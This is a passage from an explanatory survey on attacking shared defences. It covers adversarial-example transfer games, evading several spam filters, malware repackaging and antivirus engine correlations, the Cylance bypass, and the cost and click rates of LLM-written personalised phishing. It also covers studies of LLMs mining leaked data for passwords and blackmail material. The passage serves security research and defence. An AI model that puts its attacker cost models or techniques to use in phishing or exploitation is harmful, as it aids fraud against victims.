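| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

On average, attacks worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended, although two of the weakest attacks were exceptions on the defended ImageNet models. The defended substitute's robustness made little difference. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended substitutes, which made defended models look safer than they are. On CIFAR-10, the best attack using an undefended substitute raised the defended models' error by 4.6 points, compared with 17.2 points for the best attack using a defended one.

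Since matching helps, an attacker would like to know whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues work out what this knowledge is worth. For one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet, called VNI-FGSM, the error rates are:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended substitute** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Defended substitute** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If neither side sees the other's choice, both randomise in equilibrium. The learner uses an undefended model 22% of the time, the attacker uses a defended substitute 95% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%. A learner who has to pick one kind of model and reveal it does best with a defended one. The attacker then also uses a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%, which is 0.34 percentage points higher.

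Revealing the choice made the learner lose between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, revealing the choice made the learner lose 0.18 points on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10.

These losses are small, and they depend on the game's rule that a learner who reveals its choice can't randomise. In a zero-sum game like this one, a learner could publish its probabilities and lose nothing, as long as it kept each draw secret. Secrecy helps the learner much more against an attacker who guesses badly. For example, an attacker who assumed that every CIFAR-10 model was undefended would give up most of his possible gain against the defended ones.

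The game has only one learner, but its results can also apply to a group of organisations. Suppose 22% use undefended models, the rest use defended ones, and an attacker must send the same image to all of them. His average success rate is the same as against one learner who chooses between the two models at random in those proportions. A public list of who uses which model wouldn't help him, because everyone gets the same image. If he could prepare an image for each type of model and use the list to send each organisation the matching one, the average error would rise from 36.1% to 41.1%.

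The game also counts only attacked images. On ordinary images, the error rate of defended ImageNet models was about four percentage points higher than that of undefended ones. Based on the averages for VNI-FGSM, an undefended model makes fewer mistakes overall unless at least 16% of its inputs are attacks, even if the attacker always knows whether the model is defended. Raff and colleagues describe the same trade-off for companies.

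### One attack against every small defender

Experiments can show that an attack transfers to the models researchers tested, but an attacker would like to know that it will also work on untested models. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) ask when a single attack can work against every defender with limited computing power. The defenders may have learned from different data and work in completely different ways. Computing power is measured by the number of logic gates in a circuit that performs the computation.

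In their definition, an attack is a procedure that produces inputs, possibly at random. It is transferable if two things are true of every defender below a certain size:

- The defender gives a wrong answer with at least some fixed probability.
- The defender flags the attacker's inputs as suspicious about as often as it flags ordinary ones.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. The attacker could send gibberish that nobody can classify, but defenders would notice it. He could also forward an ordinary message without anyone noticing, but most defenders would classify it correctly.

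The main theorem is about classification, where each input has exactly one right answer. It shows, roughly, that every such task a learner can master with modest resources has an attack of size S that transfers to all defenders smaller than about the square root of S, a defence of size S that withstands all attackers smaller than about the square root of S, or both. If S is a million gates, for example, the square root is a thousand gates, ignoring constants and logarithms.

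The proof sets up a zero-sum game. Each row is a small attacker circuit, each column is a small defender circuit, and each entry is higher if the defender answers correctly or can tell the attack from ordinary inputs. Either side can play almost optimally by choosing at random from a fairly short list of its circuits. A list of about a thousand circuits with a thousand gates each has about a million gates in total, which is where the square root comes from. If the attackers have the advantage in the game, their list is the transferable attack.

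If the defenders have the advantage, the proof uses their list to build a defence. The defender publishes an ordinary model and secretly tosses a coin. Depending on the result, the defender flags either the inputs that the list marks as suspicious or those on which the list and the published model give different answers. Each input has only one right answer, so when the two differ, at least one is wrong.

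This argument fails for generative tasks, such as writing a reply, because two different answers can both be right. Gluch and colleagues use several cryptographic assumptions to construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor a fixed defence when the stronger side's advantage is somewhat less than quadratic. A defender can still succeed at this task by doing extra computation after it sees the input.

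They also give an example of a classification task on which no small defender is safe. Each ordinary input contains an encrypted bit and an unencrypted copy of it, and the defender has to identify the encrypted bit, which it can do by reading the copy. The attacker replaces the copy with a random bit, so a defender that relies on it is wrong half the time. No defender can do much better, or detect the change, without breaking the encryption. Training on different data doesn't help, because no defender has the key.

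The theorem doesn't settle whether spam or malware has this property, because it doesn't establish which of its two alternatives holds for a given task. It also allows the attacker to send any input, while a spammer has to keep his offer in the message, so an attack that exists in the theorem may be useless to him. The defence works only against attackers with much less computing power than the defender, so it is little help to the law firm if the spammer has more.

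The guarantees can also be weak. With one choice of constants, the attack fools each small defender at least 21% of the time. The alternative is a defence that gets fewer than 54% of an attacker's inputs wrong or flags them at a rate at least 0.1 points away from normal. A coin toss would meet the 54% limit, since there are only two possible answers and it would be wrong 50% of the time. Another choice lowers the 54% to 25%, but the attack then has to succeed only 10% of the time.

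A success rate of 21% would be poor for an attacker with one victim, but it could be enough for one who writes to everyone, because he doesn't need to beat every filter. If every filter has at least a 21% chance of misjudging a random draw from the attack, then a draw gets past at least 21% of the filters on average.

### Getting past several filters at once

Each additional filter offers the spammer another possible gain but adds a condition his message has to meet. *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (Stevens and Lowd, 2013) studies the difficulty of meeting several such conditions at once. A single linear filter is the easy case, and Lowd and Meek gave efficient methods for evading one in 2005. If every word is equally easy to add, the spammer can rank the words by how far they lower the score and add them in that order.

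With several filters there is no single ranking. Suppose six organisations each need one good word, and the spammer knows which words work where:

- "schedule" works at organisations 1, 2, 3 and 4
- "regards" works at 1, 2 and 5
- "minutes" works at 3, 4 and 6

"Schedule" looks like the best choice, but an attacker who starts with it also needs "regards" and "minutes", which would have been enough on their own. Finding the smallest set of words in general is the set cover problem, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case.

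This protects the organisations less than it seems to, because the spammer doesn't need the smallest set. If he always adds the word that works at the most remaining organisations, he never needs more than about nine times the minimum number of words for 3,000 organisations, and he usually needs far fewer. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* reaches a similar conclusion for an attacker who doesn't know the filters but can send test messages. If either the accepted or the blocked inputs form a convex region, he can find an evasion that changes his message little more than necessary, and the number of queries grows only moderately with the number of features. The inputs that several linear filters all accept form such a region, but he would have to learn whether each test message got past all of the filters. The method also treats features as continuous, while a word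 is either in a message or not.

The attacker faces a further difficulty when one learner owns several models. Suppose the spammer can add only one word, and each word he could choose gets him past one of two filters but not both. If he always picks the same word, a learner who owns both filters will use the one that still catches him. Perdomo and Singer show that the attacker in such a game needs to randomise. Randomising matters less when the filters have separate owners, because the law firm can't switch to the hospital's filter when it notices that the spam contains "meeting", so either word gets the spammer into one of the two organisations.

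For most spammers, the main obstacle is probably that extra words make the message less effective. Suppose 1,000 organisations are worth the same to a spammer, and each added word puts off 5% of the remaining readers. The table shows the spammer's best choice in three cases. A value of 1 is what the spammer gains when one organisation receives the original, unpadded message.

| How the 1,000 filters are related | Words added | Organisations reached | Total value |
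|---|---|---|---|
| One word beats them all | 1 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Ten groups of 100, each with its own word | 10 | 1,000 | 599 |
| Each filter needs a different word | 19 | 19 | 7.2 |

In the last case he stops after 19 words, even if there are a million organisations, because a twentieth word would lose him as much from the first 19 organisations as it gained from the new one.

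## Malware files and the antivirus engines that judge them

A spammer who adds words to one message to get it past many filters makes the message worse with each word. Someone who spreads malware can partly avoid this problem, because software can turn one malicious program into a different file for each victim without changing what the program does.

### Files found on only one computer

*Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017) analyzes records of billions of program files on 100 million computers whose owners shared data with the makers of Norton antivirus. It defines a singleton as a file that appeared on exactly one machine. It distinguishes files by their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents that change if a single bit of the file changes.

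About 89% of all program files in 2015 were singletons, up from 81% in 2012. The 2015 share rises to 94% if it includes every file seen only once so far, which matters because an antivirus program has to classify a file before anyone knows whether it will turn up elsewhere. Among known malware files, the share of singletons rose from 75% to 86% over the same period.

More recent data from VirusTotal, an online service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines, suggest a similar pattern. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) analysed a year of the service's output, 328 million reports on 235 million files. That is an average of about 1.4 reports per file, so at least 60% of the files had only one report.

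Harmless unique files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1, so a unique file isn't necessarily suspicious. Microsoft's .NET system, for example, creates unique files by compiling programs on each computer to suit its hardware. Other companies write a serial number into each copy of a program, and an interrupted download also leaves a file that nobody else has.

The 86% figure also makes shared malware look rarer than it is. Suppose one criminal sends 1,000 victims a different file each, and another sends the same file to 1,000 victims. Then 1,000 of the 1,001 files are singletons, but half of the victims received a shared file. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 800 malware families (groups of related malicious programs). In 31% of the families, every file was a singleton, and these families accounted for over 80% of all malicious singletons. But 60% of the families used no singletons,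 so a good deal of malware is one file sent to many people.

### How one program becomes many files

A tool called a packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches code that restores the program when it runs. If the packer uses a different key each time, the stored files and their hashes differ, but the program inside stays the same. Storm's bots similarly filled the gaps in a spam template with random text.

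Packers are cheap or free, and criminals have several reasons to use them. An antivirus company can block one common file much more easily than thousands of rare ones. Packing also makes a program harder to study, and a variety of files makes it harder to work out who wrote the malware or how far it has spread. Li and colleagues think the variety is sometimes only a welcome by-product.

With repackaging, the attack does the same thing to every learner but takes a different form for each. The 2018 game doesn't allow for this because it has a single altered table, X′, whereas repackaging gives learner i its own version, X′ᵢ.

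How much repackaging matters depends partly on what the learner examines. If the law firm only checks hashes against a list of known malware, every repackaged file is new to it, and a warning from the hospital doesn't help. If the firm runs each file in a protected environment and watches what it does, repackaging makes little difference, and the firm and the hospital still face one shared attack.

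It also depends on how the attacker chooses the versions. If the packer picks its keys at random, nobody's filter influences the file that anyone receives. The attack is then a shared procedure instead of a shared file, which fits the definition that Gluch and colleagues use. But if the attacker tailors each version to the filter that will judge it, his cost becomes

Σᵢ (‖X′ᵢθᵢ − z‖² + λ‖X′ᵢ − X‖²).

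Each term in this sum contains only one learner's weights, so the game splits into n separate two-player games, and the hospital's choice of filter no longer affects what the law firm receives.

Even an attacker who can see every filter may do better with one shared file than with a tailored file for each. In the earlier example where the law firm's and the hospital's weights had an overlap of 0.6, the best shared file has a total cost of about 49, while two tailored files cost 64 because he has to make the changes twice. When the overlap was −0.6, the shared file costs about 91 and the tailored files still cost 64. So in these examples he makes separate files only if a change that helps against one filter hurts against the other.

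This cost formula doesn't fit a real packer well, since a packer can produce another random version with almost no effort. Tailoring takes more work because the attacker has to learn something about each filter. Li and colleagues describe much of the variety in malware as superficial changes made after the program is finished, which sounds more like random repackaging than tailoring.

### Judging a file that nobody has seen before

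Some of the most reliable ways to judge a file use information about the computers on which it has appeared. They can't protect the first victim, and for most malware files the first victim is also the last. Li and colleagues therefore built a detector for singletons that works in three steps:

- It looks at the other software on the computer to predict whether harmless singletons are likely there. Programming tools make them more likely, for instance.
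- It compares the file's name, location and size with those of known harmless singletons and clears close matches. It requires a closer match on computers where it doesn't expect harmless singletons.
- It passes the remaining files to a support vector machine with about 1,300 features, including words in the file's name, details of its internal layout and the Windows functions it uses.

The test data consisted of 200,000 malicious and 16 million harmless singletons. At its best setting, the detector caught 92.1% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless ones. Harmless files are so much more common that, at those rates, the full collection would produce more false alarms (about 224,000) than correct ones (about 184,000).

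Li and colleagues did not unpack any files, so their detector had to rely on what packing left visible. They found that the packing itself is recognisable, because criminals and legitimate companies mostly change their files in different ways. An attacker who sends a different file to every victim can therefore still leave similar traces in all of them. A detector that looks for those traces benefits from other victims' experience, much as a spam filter does when a campaign uses one template.

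They also tested the last step against a simulated attacker who could change 5% or 10% of the features. They measured performance as the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. For the support vector machine, this chance fell to 0.92 against the weaker attacker and 0.88 against the stronger one. Without an attacker, a neural network that used only file names and locations did almost as well as the support vector machine, but its performance fell to 0.857 against the weaker attacker and 0.78 against the stronger one.

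This is another two-player test, and it treats every feature as equally hard to change. In practice, an attacker can easily rename a file but can't easily remove a Windows function that the program needs. Even renaming may make the attack less effective if the old name persuaded people to open the file. *Would a File by Any Other Name Seem as Malicious?* (2019) suggests, without measuring it, that attackers choose names by hand in small targeted attacks and generate them automatically in large ones, which may leave a pattern that a detector can learn.

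### How engines change their minds

A criminal who sends malware to everyone faces many antivirus products, but some of them may be almost the same learner. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) collected evidence on this from VirusTotal, using 14,423 Windows program files that users had first submitted on 31 August 2018. About half had a malicious label from at least one engine. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan the files daily for 13 months and recorded the labels from 65 engines.

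The engines changed their labels about 2.6 million times, and 68% of these changes were part of glitches in which a label flipped and then flipped back the next day. Two-thirds of the changes came with an update to the engine. Another 15% happened even though the engine's version and update date stayed the same, and Zhu and colleagues couldn't explain why. An attacker who tests a file one day therefore can't be sure it will get the same label the next day.

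Researchers often combine the labels by calling a file malicious if enough engines flag it. The table shows how the required number affects the stability of the result.

| Engines required | Files whose combined label changed during the 13 months |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

Of 93 papers that explained how they used VirusTotal's labels, 50 counted a file as malicious if even one engine flagged it. Many experiments on malware detectors may therefore have used labels that would have been different on another day.

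### Which engines move together

Zhu and colleagues then compared the engines' labels over time and found five groups of engines with very similar histories. The largest contained GData, ESET-NOD32, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, two engines from this group had almost identical label histories for 98% of the files. Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines formed another group, for which the average was 97%. The other three groups were pairs with an obvious connection. For example, ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine, and AVG and Avast had merged.

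If each group counts as one learner, the 65 engines amount to 54 learners. A looser definition of similarity puts 28 engines into one group, which reduces the count to 38. That is still far more than one learner, but counting this way gives an engine with a handful of users the same weight as Microsoft's. A criminal would care more about how many computers each group protects.

Similar labels are also weak evidence that engines share a method, because two good engines will agree whenever both are right. About half of the files had no malicious label from any engine at the start, so much of the agreement may come from engines being right. Label changes on the same day are stronger evidence of a shared method. In one example, five engines from the largest group switched their labels on a file back and forth in an identical pattern for a year.

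Shared mistakes are even better evidence, and Zhu and colleagues found some in a smaller experiment. They took four known ransomware programs, each of which 49 to 56 engines already recognised, and made 60 new versions with each of two commercial protection tools. They also made 80 new versions of two harmless programs in the same way. By the end of the test, about three-quarters of the engines caught nearly all the ransomware packaged with one tool, but only about a quarter did so when the same programs were packaged with the other.

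About three-quarters of the engines also flagged at least one of the repackaged harmless programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines produced almost no false alarms on 156 ordinary harmless programs, so the packaging probably misled them. Zhu and colleagues had to require malicious labels from about 45 engines or more to catch half of the ransomware while keeping at least 95% of the alarms correct. Some harmless files must therefore have misled more than 40 engines. Engines from different companies can make the same mistake because they rely on the same clue, although the sample was small, with two harmless programs and four malicious ones.

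Engines may also learn from one another. Zhu and colleagues looked for cases in which one engine changed a label and another made the same change within a week. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit often followed other engines in this way. They may have copied the labels, but Zhu and colleagues point out that several engines could also be reacting to the same outside source at different speeds. In a shorter test on Android apps, these four engines tended to lead. If engines do learn from one another, one company's discovery protects other companies' customers a few days later, a positive externality like the one from shared spam lists.

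However, VirusTotal's results don't exactly match those of the products customers use. Zhu and colleagues installed desktop products from 36 of the companies and scanned the repackaged ransomware offline. On average, a company's desktop and VirusTotal versions gave different results for more than a quarter of these files. For most companies, the VirusTotal version caught more malware and raised more false alarms than the desktop version.

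### Lists of threats that hardly overlap

Organisations can also buy threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their tools. Much of it comes as lists of indicators, such as internet addresses, domain names and hashes of malicious files. If different companies sold nearly the same lists, their customers would miss the same threats.

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared lists of threat indicators from two leading sellers. High-end services of this kind cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 groups of attackers that both sellers claimed to track, the lists shared on average only 2.8% of internet addresses, 4.0% of domain names and 2.5% of file hashes per group. Less than 1% of either seller's indicators appeared in any one of four free lists.

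Repackaging is at most part of the reason so few hashes matched. If every victim receives a different file, two companies can watch the same campaign and never record the same hash. But addresses and domain names, which repackaging doesn't change, matched almost as rarely.

It's more likely that each company sees only a small part of what attackers do. Over five months in 2018, the two lists had 44 indicators in common, which was 13% of one seller's list and 1.3% of the other's. If the sellers searched independently and every indicator was equally easy to find, the larger list would contain about 13% of all indicators, the smaller one about 1.3%, and the two together about 14%. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. The sellers miss even more if they tend to find the same easy indicators, but each may cover its own part better if they watch different industries or countries.

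When both sellers listed an indicator, the slower one listed it more than a month later on average, though this comes from only a few dozen cases. That is too late to help with most attacks. A security manager at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that he often heard of threats sooner from other companies in his industry than from the sellers he paid.

Customers of different sellers are therefore unlikely to have the same information, but this independence mostly means that they miss different things. Adding participants doesn't necessarily help. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) followed a volunteer group of over 4,000 members that shared threat information during the COVID-19 pandemic. It found that the group mostly collected what industry sources had already published. The number of members was therefore a poor guide to the number of separate observations.

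### One weakness in every customer's detector

Cylance's customers were at the other extreme, because they all relied on the same neural network to detect malware. On 18 July 2019, the researchers Ashkenazy and Zini announced how they had got malicious files past it.

According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers reported that their bypass worked for all ten of the leading malware programs for May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The whole project, including the blog post announcing it, took them about a week. They didn't contact Cylance first because they didn't consider the weakness a software vulnerability.

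BlackBerry (2019), which sold the product, confirmed the problem but disputed that it was a "universal bypass". It said the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Both sides could be right, since another layer of protection may still catch a file that fools the neural network. BlackBerry had already fixed the version that scores files on its own servers and promised an update for customers' computers within days. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, lists the product as affected before 21 July, which was three days after the announcement.

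In the 2018 game's terms, the customers were identical learners, so a week of work on one model was enough to attack them all. The weakness is in the model, not in any particular file, so repackaging makes no difference. Criminals could have applied the same change to thousands of different malicious programs, and a list of those programs' hashes would have been of little use.

The shared model also made the repair easier. Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that its customers received the patch automatically, so one company's work removed the weakness for all of them. If the customers had trained a thousand unrelated detectors, each customer would have had to find and fix its own detector's weaknesses, but an attacker would have needed far more than a week to find them all.

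## Messages written for each victim by language models

Ashkenazy and Zini's week of work on Cylance's detector was worthwhile because the result applied to every customer. An attacker who writes to each person individually has to do new work for each one, so Herley's argument that most people face only generic attacks depended on what it cost to personalise a message by machine. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write and summarise, can now personalise a message for a few cents.

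### Three ways to write to 100,000 people

If an attack costs F to prepare and each message costs c, then N messages cost

C(N) = F + cN.

When a language model writes the personal message, c is the cost of some web searches and computing time. Such messages are still non-scalable in Herley's sense, but each one adds very little to the total cost.

Suppose an attacker has the addresses of 100,000 people and wants them to click on a link. He can choose between:

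- generic messages, which cost a hundredth of a cent each and get clicks from 5% of people
- automated personal messages, which cost 3 cents and get clicks from 10%
- hand-written personal messages, which take seven minutes at $7.25 an hour (about 85 cents) and get clicks from 24%

The click rates and the seven minutes are close to the results of the field trial in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), discussed below. The table shows the attacker's profit, leaving out F, for three average values of a click.

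| | Click worth 10 cents | Click worth $1 | Click worth $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $490 | $4,990 | $49,990 |
| Automated personal | −$2,000 | $7,000 | $97,000 |
| Hand-written personal | −$82,600 | −$61,000 | $155,000 |

Automated messages are most profitable if a click is worth between about 60 cents and $5.90. Above that, hand-written messages earn more, but writing 100,000 of them would take one person almost six years, so the attacker would probably keep them for the most valuable targets.

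The comparison also assumes that the attacker has nobody else to write to. For the $3,000 that the automated messages cost, he could send 30 million generic ones. Even at a hundredth of the click rate, the generic messages would get 15,000 clicks, compared with 10,000 for the automated ones. Personal messages therefore make most sense when the number of useful addresses is limited, such as when the targets are the staff of one organisation.

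Messages written for each victim by language models would be unprofitable for the kind of spam that Storm sent. Its pharmacy campaign brought in less than a thousandth of a cent per address, so a sender who spent 3 cents on each message would need to bring in about 3,800 times as much per address as Storm did to cover the cost.

Cheaper attempts also make it easier to choose victims. In Herley's city of a million people with 100 profitable victims, an attacker who needed one success in 20 attempts could find only one of them. That requirement would fit someone who spends $7.25 on each attempt and gains $145 from each victim. At 3 cents an attempt, he needs only one success in about 4,800. Using the same scores to choose targets, he could write to 18% of the city, reach 82 of the 100 victims, and cover his costs even if his emails worked only half as well as an hour of human effort. (This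 leaves out any work he has to do after a victim responds.)

### Trials on students and university staff

Early phishing emails written by language models were less convincing than those written by a skilled person. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports a trial with 112 people in which 30–44% clicked links in emails written by GPT, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set of rules for persuasion.

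In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues automated the research as well as the writing. Their program searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and used it to compose an email. The information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and in 4% it was about the wrong person. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who expected to receive marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups.

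| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by a language model | 54% |
| Written by a language model, with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so a single click changes the result by 4 percentage points. Everyone in the human-expert group received the same email, an invitation to join an interdisciplinary research project. This one template, which suited people at universities, did as well as 25 individual emails. The trial therefore suggests that a language model can write as convincingly as an expert, but it doesn't show that personal details made people more likely to click. In the groups with model-written emails, about 40% of those who explained their reaction said the personalisation made them trust the email more.

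An automated email cost about 4 cents, whereas researching and writing a comparable one by hand took 34 minutes. Heiding and colleagues estimated that an attacker who spent $16,120 building the system would recover the money after emailing about 10,000 people. They assumed Russian wages, a gain of $136 per successful attack, and one success in every 43 clicks, a typical rate of sales per click in legitimate marketing. The estimate also uses the 54% click rate, and with a rate of 10% the number of people rises to about 90,000.

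Their estimate for ordinary spam is harder to accept because they count 15 minutes of work for every email, although a spammer writes one message for everybody. If each email cost only the one cent they assume for sending it, ordinary spam would make a profit of about 36 cents per recipient instead of a loss, though still less than the automated emails.

The trial by Czybik and colleagues was much larger, covering 7,741 employees of a German university, and gave lower click rates. The researchers started with only email addresses and found public information for about half of the employees. Language models running on a single graphics processor read the first five search results for each address, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and composed an email. This took about 45 seconds and cost less than 3 cents per person. For comparison, a researcher wrote 100 emails by hand using the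 same amount of information, with seven minutes for each.

| Email | Delivered | Share of these that led to a click |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, hand-written | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personal, model-written | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, hand-written | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, model-written | 1,735 | 3.7% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the personal model-written emails because it counts those that never arrived.)

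Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. However, most people who received generic emails had no public information online, and they may have differed from those who received personalised emails in other ways too. The researchers also sent each generic email to about 300 people who did have such information. On average, 4.9% of them clicked on the hand-written email and 6.8% on the model-written one. Among similar people, the personalised emails therefore got about 2.1 times the click rate of the hand-written generic email and 1.5 times that of the model-written one, though 300 people is a small sample for such low rates.

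More information about a person didn't raise the click rate. Only 6.3% of the people with the longest profiles clicked, compared with over 12% of the others. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they tended to paraphrase it and stray from the details.

Real click rates could be higher than these, because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and the researchers used fairly small models that they could run themselves. They could also be lower, because the university set its spam filter to let all the emails through.

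### Tailored attacks beyond email

The same argument about cost applies to breaking into computers and making money from them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula:

value = (profit per victim) × (number of victims) − (cost of finding a weakness and building the attack).

When attacks are expensive to develop, an attacker looks for a weakness in software with millions of users and then does the same thing to every victim, such as locking their files for ransom. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could change this by making it cheap enough to attack programs with few users and by identifying what would be most profitable on each victim's computer. Mistakes matter little, because an attacker who fails 10% of the time loses only about 10% of his income.

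They tested parts of this with the models of early 2025:

| Task | Result | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Find passwords in half a million emails from the company Enron | Over 600, about twice as many as an ordinary tool | $60–100 (ordinary tool: $1.50) |
| Find blackmail material in the same emails | One employee's affair with a coworker | Several thousand dollars |
| Find incriminating talk in 680 Enron recordings | Three cases | Up to $15 |
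| Find private financial documents among a million web images | 12 | About $10,000 |
| Find social security numbers in scanned government files | 708 (ordinary tools: 142) | Not reported |
| Find private details in 540 of one researcher's photos | Relatives' birth dates, addresses and a medical matter | Not reported |
| Find security flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions | 19, three of them serious | $270 |
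| Operate a logged-in Facebook test account | Read messages and photos, sent a message | Not reported |
| Transfer $500 on a bank's website | Completed the necessary forms | $3 |
| Record users' passwords on five kinds of web server | Worked on all five, though one needed a manual restart | Not reported |

The study also used language models to imitate the login pages of devices on a local network. When some of the emails were translated into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, the ordinary tool found only 21 passwords, while the model's results hardly changed.

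Each test covers only part of an attack, and most assume that the attacker has already broken in. The researchers themselves checked the 54 reported flaws in the browser extensions and found that 35 of the reports were wrong. The bank's real website would have asked for a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that several of these attacks were still too expensive to be worthwhile. Each serious flaw in an extension cost $90 to find, not counting time spent checking, and each extension had fewer than 1,000 users. They expect prices to fall, and point out that GPT-4o mini found passwords better than the original GPT-4 did at launch, at less than a hundredth of the price.

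If they are right, small organisations will lose some of the protection their size gives them. A spammer wouldn't have spent an hour trying to get past the law firm's spam filter, but he might spend a few cents to have a language model try. He would still need some way to see how the filter responds, which a language model doesn't provide.

### What senders were doing by 2025

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely real senders had adopted language models, using unwanted and malicious emails that the security company Barracuda collected from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by the end of that period, models were writing 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages. In business email compromise, an attacker typically asks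 a senior employee to transfer money.

Nobody knows for certain who or what wrote a given email. The researchers assumed that people wrote every email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those emails to measure how often their detectors wrongly flagged human writing. That error rate also applies to later emails as long as human writing hasn't changed much since then.

Suppose a detector recognises 90% of machine-written emails and wrongly flags a share f of human-written ones. If it flags a share o of all emails, the true share of machine-written emails is

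(o − f) / (0.9 − f).

If a detector catches 90% of emails written by models and flags 14% of all emails, the true share written by models is about 15% when it wrongly flags 1% of human-written emails, but only 5% when it wrongly flags 10%. If it flags 51% of all emails, the true share falls only from 56% to 51%. (The 90% detection rate and both error rates are invented.) So if people's writing has come to look more like a model's, perhaps because they use better grammar checkers, the 14% figure for business email compromise could be much too high while the 51% figure for spam is roughly right. The detectors could also miss text from newer models or text that somebody has edited. The data also don't include emails that were good enough to get past Barracuda.

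These figures also give little evidence of how much spam is personalised, because a detector of machine-written text would flag an email whether the sender used a model to research the victim or just to reword a template. Most of the spam seems to be reworded templates. Barracuda shows two spam emails that look like versions of the same message, and suggests that senders try different wordings to see which get past filters and attract more clicks. The machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but were no more urgent. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

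This kind of rewording is a more capable version of what Storm's bots did when they filled in templates from dictionaries. The shares are percentages of emails, not of senders, so a few large operations could have sent much of the 51%.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives a higher figure. Its report for 2025, as quoted by AutoSPF, a company that sells email authentication, says that "AI-supported" phishing campaigns reportedly made up more than 80% of social engineering (tricking people rather than computers) worldwide. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a campaign could use AI for fake images or voices without using it to write emails. But the word "reportedly" suggests that ENISA didn't measure the share itself.

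Some detectors look for signs of a particular model's style. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (Teesside University) covers 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o and reports that a classifier based on features such as sentence complexity and urgent language was right 96% of the time. With so few emails from only one model, it's hard to say how well the classifier would work on emails from other models.

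Code can have a recognisable style too. Sublime Security describes Microsoft's analysis of an August 2025 phishing campaign against US organisations. The code in the attached files had a needlessly elaborate structure and long descriptive names followed by random characters. Microsoft took these as signs that a language model had written it, but its evidence came from another AI system, and human programmers can also write such code.

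### One generator, many versions

Suppose the same program writes the law firm an email about one of its cases and the hospital an email about a medical conference. A spam filter that looks for repeated text would find none, and the template patterns of Pitsillidis and colleagues would probably fail for the same reason. When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial filter on their emails, it flagged one of the 3,949.

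But their emails did have something in common, because the program chose the senders from a limited list. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have blocked the campaign using the senders' names. If the hospital had noticed the pattern first, it could have warned the law firm.

An attacker can vary the senders as well, but this costs more than varying the text. Heiding and colleagues assume that a new domain name costs about $1 and can send about 100 emails before spam filters start to block it. A new domain for every victim would raise the cost of an automated email from 3 cents to over $1. At a click rate of 10%, the value of a click needed to break even would go from 30 cents to over $10.

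Machine-written text is a less useful clue, because legitimate senders use language models too. Suppose models write 51% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail. In the four-word filter, "written by a model" would get a weight of about +1.4, less than the weight of "click". If models wrote 40% of legitimate mail, the weight would fall to about +0.4.

A filter can instead check for features that rewording doesn't change. *PiMRef* (2025) does this with a database of known facts. For example, an email whose sender claims to be a bank is suspicious if it comes from a domain the bank doesn't own, however well the text suits the recipient.

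Language models can also identify the intent behind an email. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious, and none of the 18 legitimate ones. But 18 is a small sample, so a filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them.

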